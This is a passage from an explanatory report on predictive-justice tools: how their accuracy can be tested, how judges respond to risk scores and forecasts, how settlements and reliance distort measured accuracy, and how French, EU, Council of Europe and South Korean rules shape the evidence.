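A law firm can test a product without waiting for the vendor. It can run the product on its own pending cases, store the forecasts where the lawyers handling those cases can't see them, and compare them with the results. With 200 cases, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about six points either way. That is precise enough to show that a product advertised as 90% accurate falls short, but not to choose between two similar products.

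### How judges respond to scores

The only sizeable field evidence on judges who receive computer predictions comes from tools that score a defendant's risk, such as the Public Safety Assessment. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw the tool's score in a randomly chosen subset of them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges given the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They were no better than judges without it at telling who would reoffend, and this held across gender and race.

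The 70% agreement rate exaggerates the tool's influence. If judges would have made the recommended choice in 65% of cases anyway, the score changed very few decisions. The trial found no measurable improvement, but it could have missed an effect smaller than about four percentage points. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, so if the two groups were of similar size, chance alone could shift a comparison by that much in either direction.

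Results are more favourable in studies without random assignment. In a 2019 review of 22 such studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If judges would have incarcerated 50 of 100 defendants without a tool, that ratio implies about 39 with one. However, the reviewers rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and considered the overall evidence weak.

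Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had a modest effect at most on judges' decisions, partly because judges often override them. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority improved on the algorithm's bail decisions by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to detain people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble.

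In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from sentencing recommendations were associated with defendants' age, employment, marital status and race. For Black defendants, the departures were associated with longer sentences. They also found that the recommendations lost influence over time, although critics had feared that busy judges would come to rely on them.

This evidence applies only partly to court forecasts. It shows that an accurate tool may change little when judges are free to ignore it, which fits what happened in Rennes and Douai. But a risk score is about the defendant, while a court forecast is about what other judges would probably do. Judges may resist a forecast more strongly because they see it as a threat to their independence, or follow it more readily because an appeal court might agree with it. Most of the risk studies are also American and cover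 only a few tools, usually simple points scales.

These findings don't cover law firms and insurers, which have no duty to judge each case on its own facts. An insurer with thousands of claims might well follow a forecast almost every time.

### When people act on the forecasts

When judges follow a model's forecasts, its measured accuracy rises even if the forecasts don't improve. Suppose judges deciding on their own agree with the model in 70% of cases. If they then adopt its forecast without further thought in 40% of cases and decide the rest as before, its measured accuracy rises to 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. If they adopted every forecast, it would reach 100%. Developers who retrain the model on the new rulings will train it partly on its own output.

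Settlements can instead lower a model's measured accuracy. The judges whom Licoppe and Dumoulin interviewed expected lawyers with such tools to settle more routine cases. Licoppe and Dumoulin add that courts would then hear a larger share of complex and unusual ones. Suppose a model is right in 90% of 600 routine disputes and 55% of 400 hard ones, or 76% overall. If the parties use its clear forecasts to settle 400 of the routine disputes, its accuracy on the remaining 600 cases is only about 67%.

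Settlement amounts also stop being independent evidence. If a tool predicts €20,000 for an injury, the insurer offers that amount and the victim accepts, the forecast seems accurate even if a court would have awarded €24,000. The tool's influence on settlements isn't always bad for victims. One of the judges pointed out that insurers' opening offers tended to be lower than court awards in similar cases, and that victims who could see the usual awards would be better able to refuse.

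Licoppe and Dumoulin report an argument in favour of forecasting tools, that a shift towards unusual cases might give judges back some of the freedom that forecasts take away in routine ones, because unusual cases leave them more room to decide for themselves. They don't take a side on it, but they point out that people made the same argument when France introduced faster criminal procedures, and that the result was more pressure to be productive and punitive, mainly on prosecutors but also on judges.

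Researchers can still test a model after people start using it if they plan for it. They can withhold the forecast in a randomly chosen share of cases, as in the risk-score trial, and measure accuracy only on those. They can also have the model forecast every case and seal some of the forecasts until the ruling. A court would have to accept that some judges go without a tool it considers helpful, which is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the tool helps. The comparison also weakens over time if judges remember the forecasts they saw in other cases.

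### Whether a forecast helps a judge decide

Bex and Prakken argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that a prediction alone gives a judge no useful information about the case at hand. They also consider what people might mean when they hope that prediction tools will make courts more predictable.

Consistency can mean that different judges would decide the same case in the same way. Requiring all judges to follow one algorithm would guarantee this, but the algorithm may have learned from wrong decisions, and its output would come to count as the correct answer. If judges only consult the algorithm, its test score doesn't give them the probability that its prediction is correct in an individual case. Consistency can also mean that courts treat similar cases alike. A text-based model can't guarantee this, because it may treat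 two cases as alike when a small difference in wording matters a great deal in law.

Relying on statistical predictions is easier to justify when the aim is to make fewer mistakes in the long run. A bank can sensibly use statistics about groups of customers to decide on loans, just as an insurer can rely on forecasts that are right on average. Bex and Prakken would see no principled reason against relying on a model in court if following it provably reduced errors and if that were the aim of judging. But they think most legal procedures aim at justice in the individual case.

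There is some evidence that a model can make better bail decisions than the judges it imitates. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' release decisions, without data on who went on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations, its choices still reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. A plausible reason is that the model learns the judges' general policy without the distractions of a particular day. This finding is the strongest reason to think a forecast could be useful to a judge.

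But researchers could show this only because later arrests and missed court dates are on record. Nobody can show that the averaged judge makes fewer mistakes in a custody ruling or a damages award. A judge who drafts a sentence of 36 months and learns that colleagues usually give 24 has a reason to reread the file, but the difference alone doesn't justify changing the sentence.

Bex and Prakken therefore focus on the explanation. If a system can identify the legal factors behind its prediction, a judge can weigh them like an argument in a law journal and ignore the prediction itself. A list of words that correlated with past outcomes would not be enough. Testing whether explanations help would require legal experts to rate their quality, and experiments in which real judges decide cases with and without them. Bex and Prakken knew of few such studies, but recall that Dutch researchers ran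 user tests of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s with officials who decided benefit claims.

### Rules that shape the evidence

France's ban on analysing judges by name also covers ranking them, as the justice ministry confirmed in an answer to the deputy Fasquelle (2018). The software in the 2017 trial could pick out the rulings of a single judge, the feature its users liked most. A company that offered the public this feature now would risk prosecution. So would a researcher who published how well a model forecasts each named judge, though both can still compare courts.

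The *Charte éthique européenne d’utilisation de l’IA dans les systèmes judiciaires*, by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), sorts uses of AI into four groups, from those to encourage to those that call for "the most extreme reservations". It puts forecasting court decisions in the third group, which it advises courts to consider only after further scientific work.

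The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. A forecasting product that only law firms or insurers use generally falls outside this category. Developers of high-risk systems must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. This should give courts figures they can question, but it doesn't oblige developers to publish their test cases. The requirement was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

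South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025, whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh found that Korean engineers and lawyers had done almost all their work on court prediction separately. They found no study with authors from both fields and no evaluation of a Korean model by a legal scholar. They want the courts to arrange controlled access to case data and build simple models that lawyers can interpret before putting any system into use.
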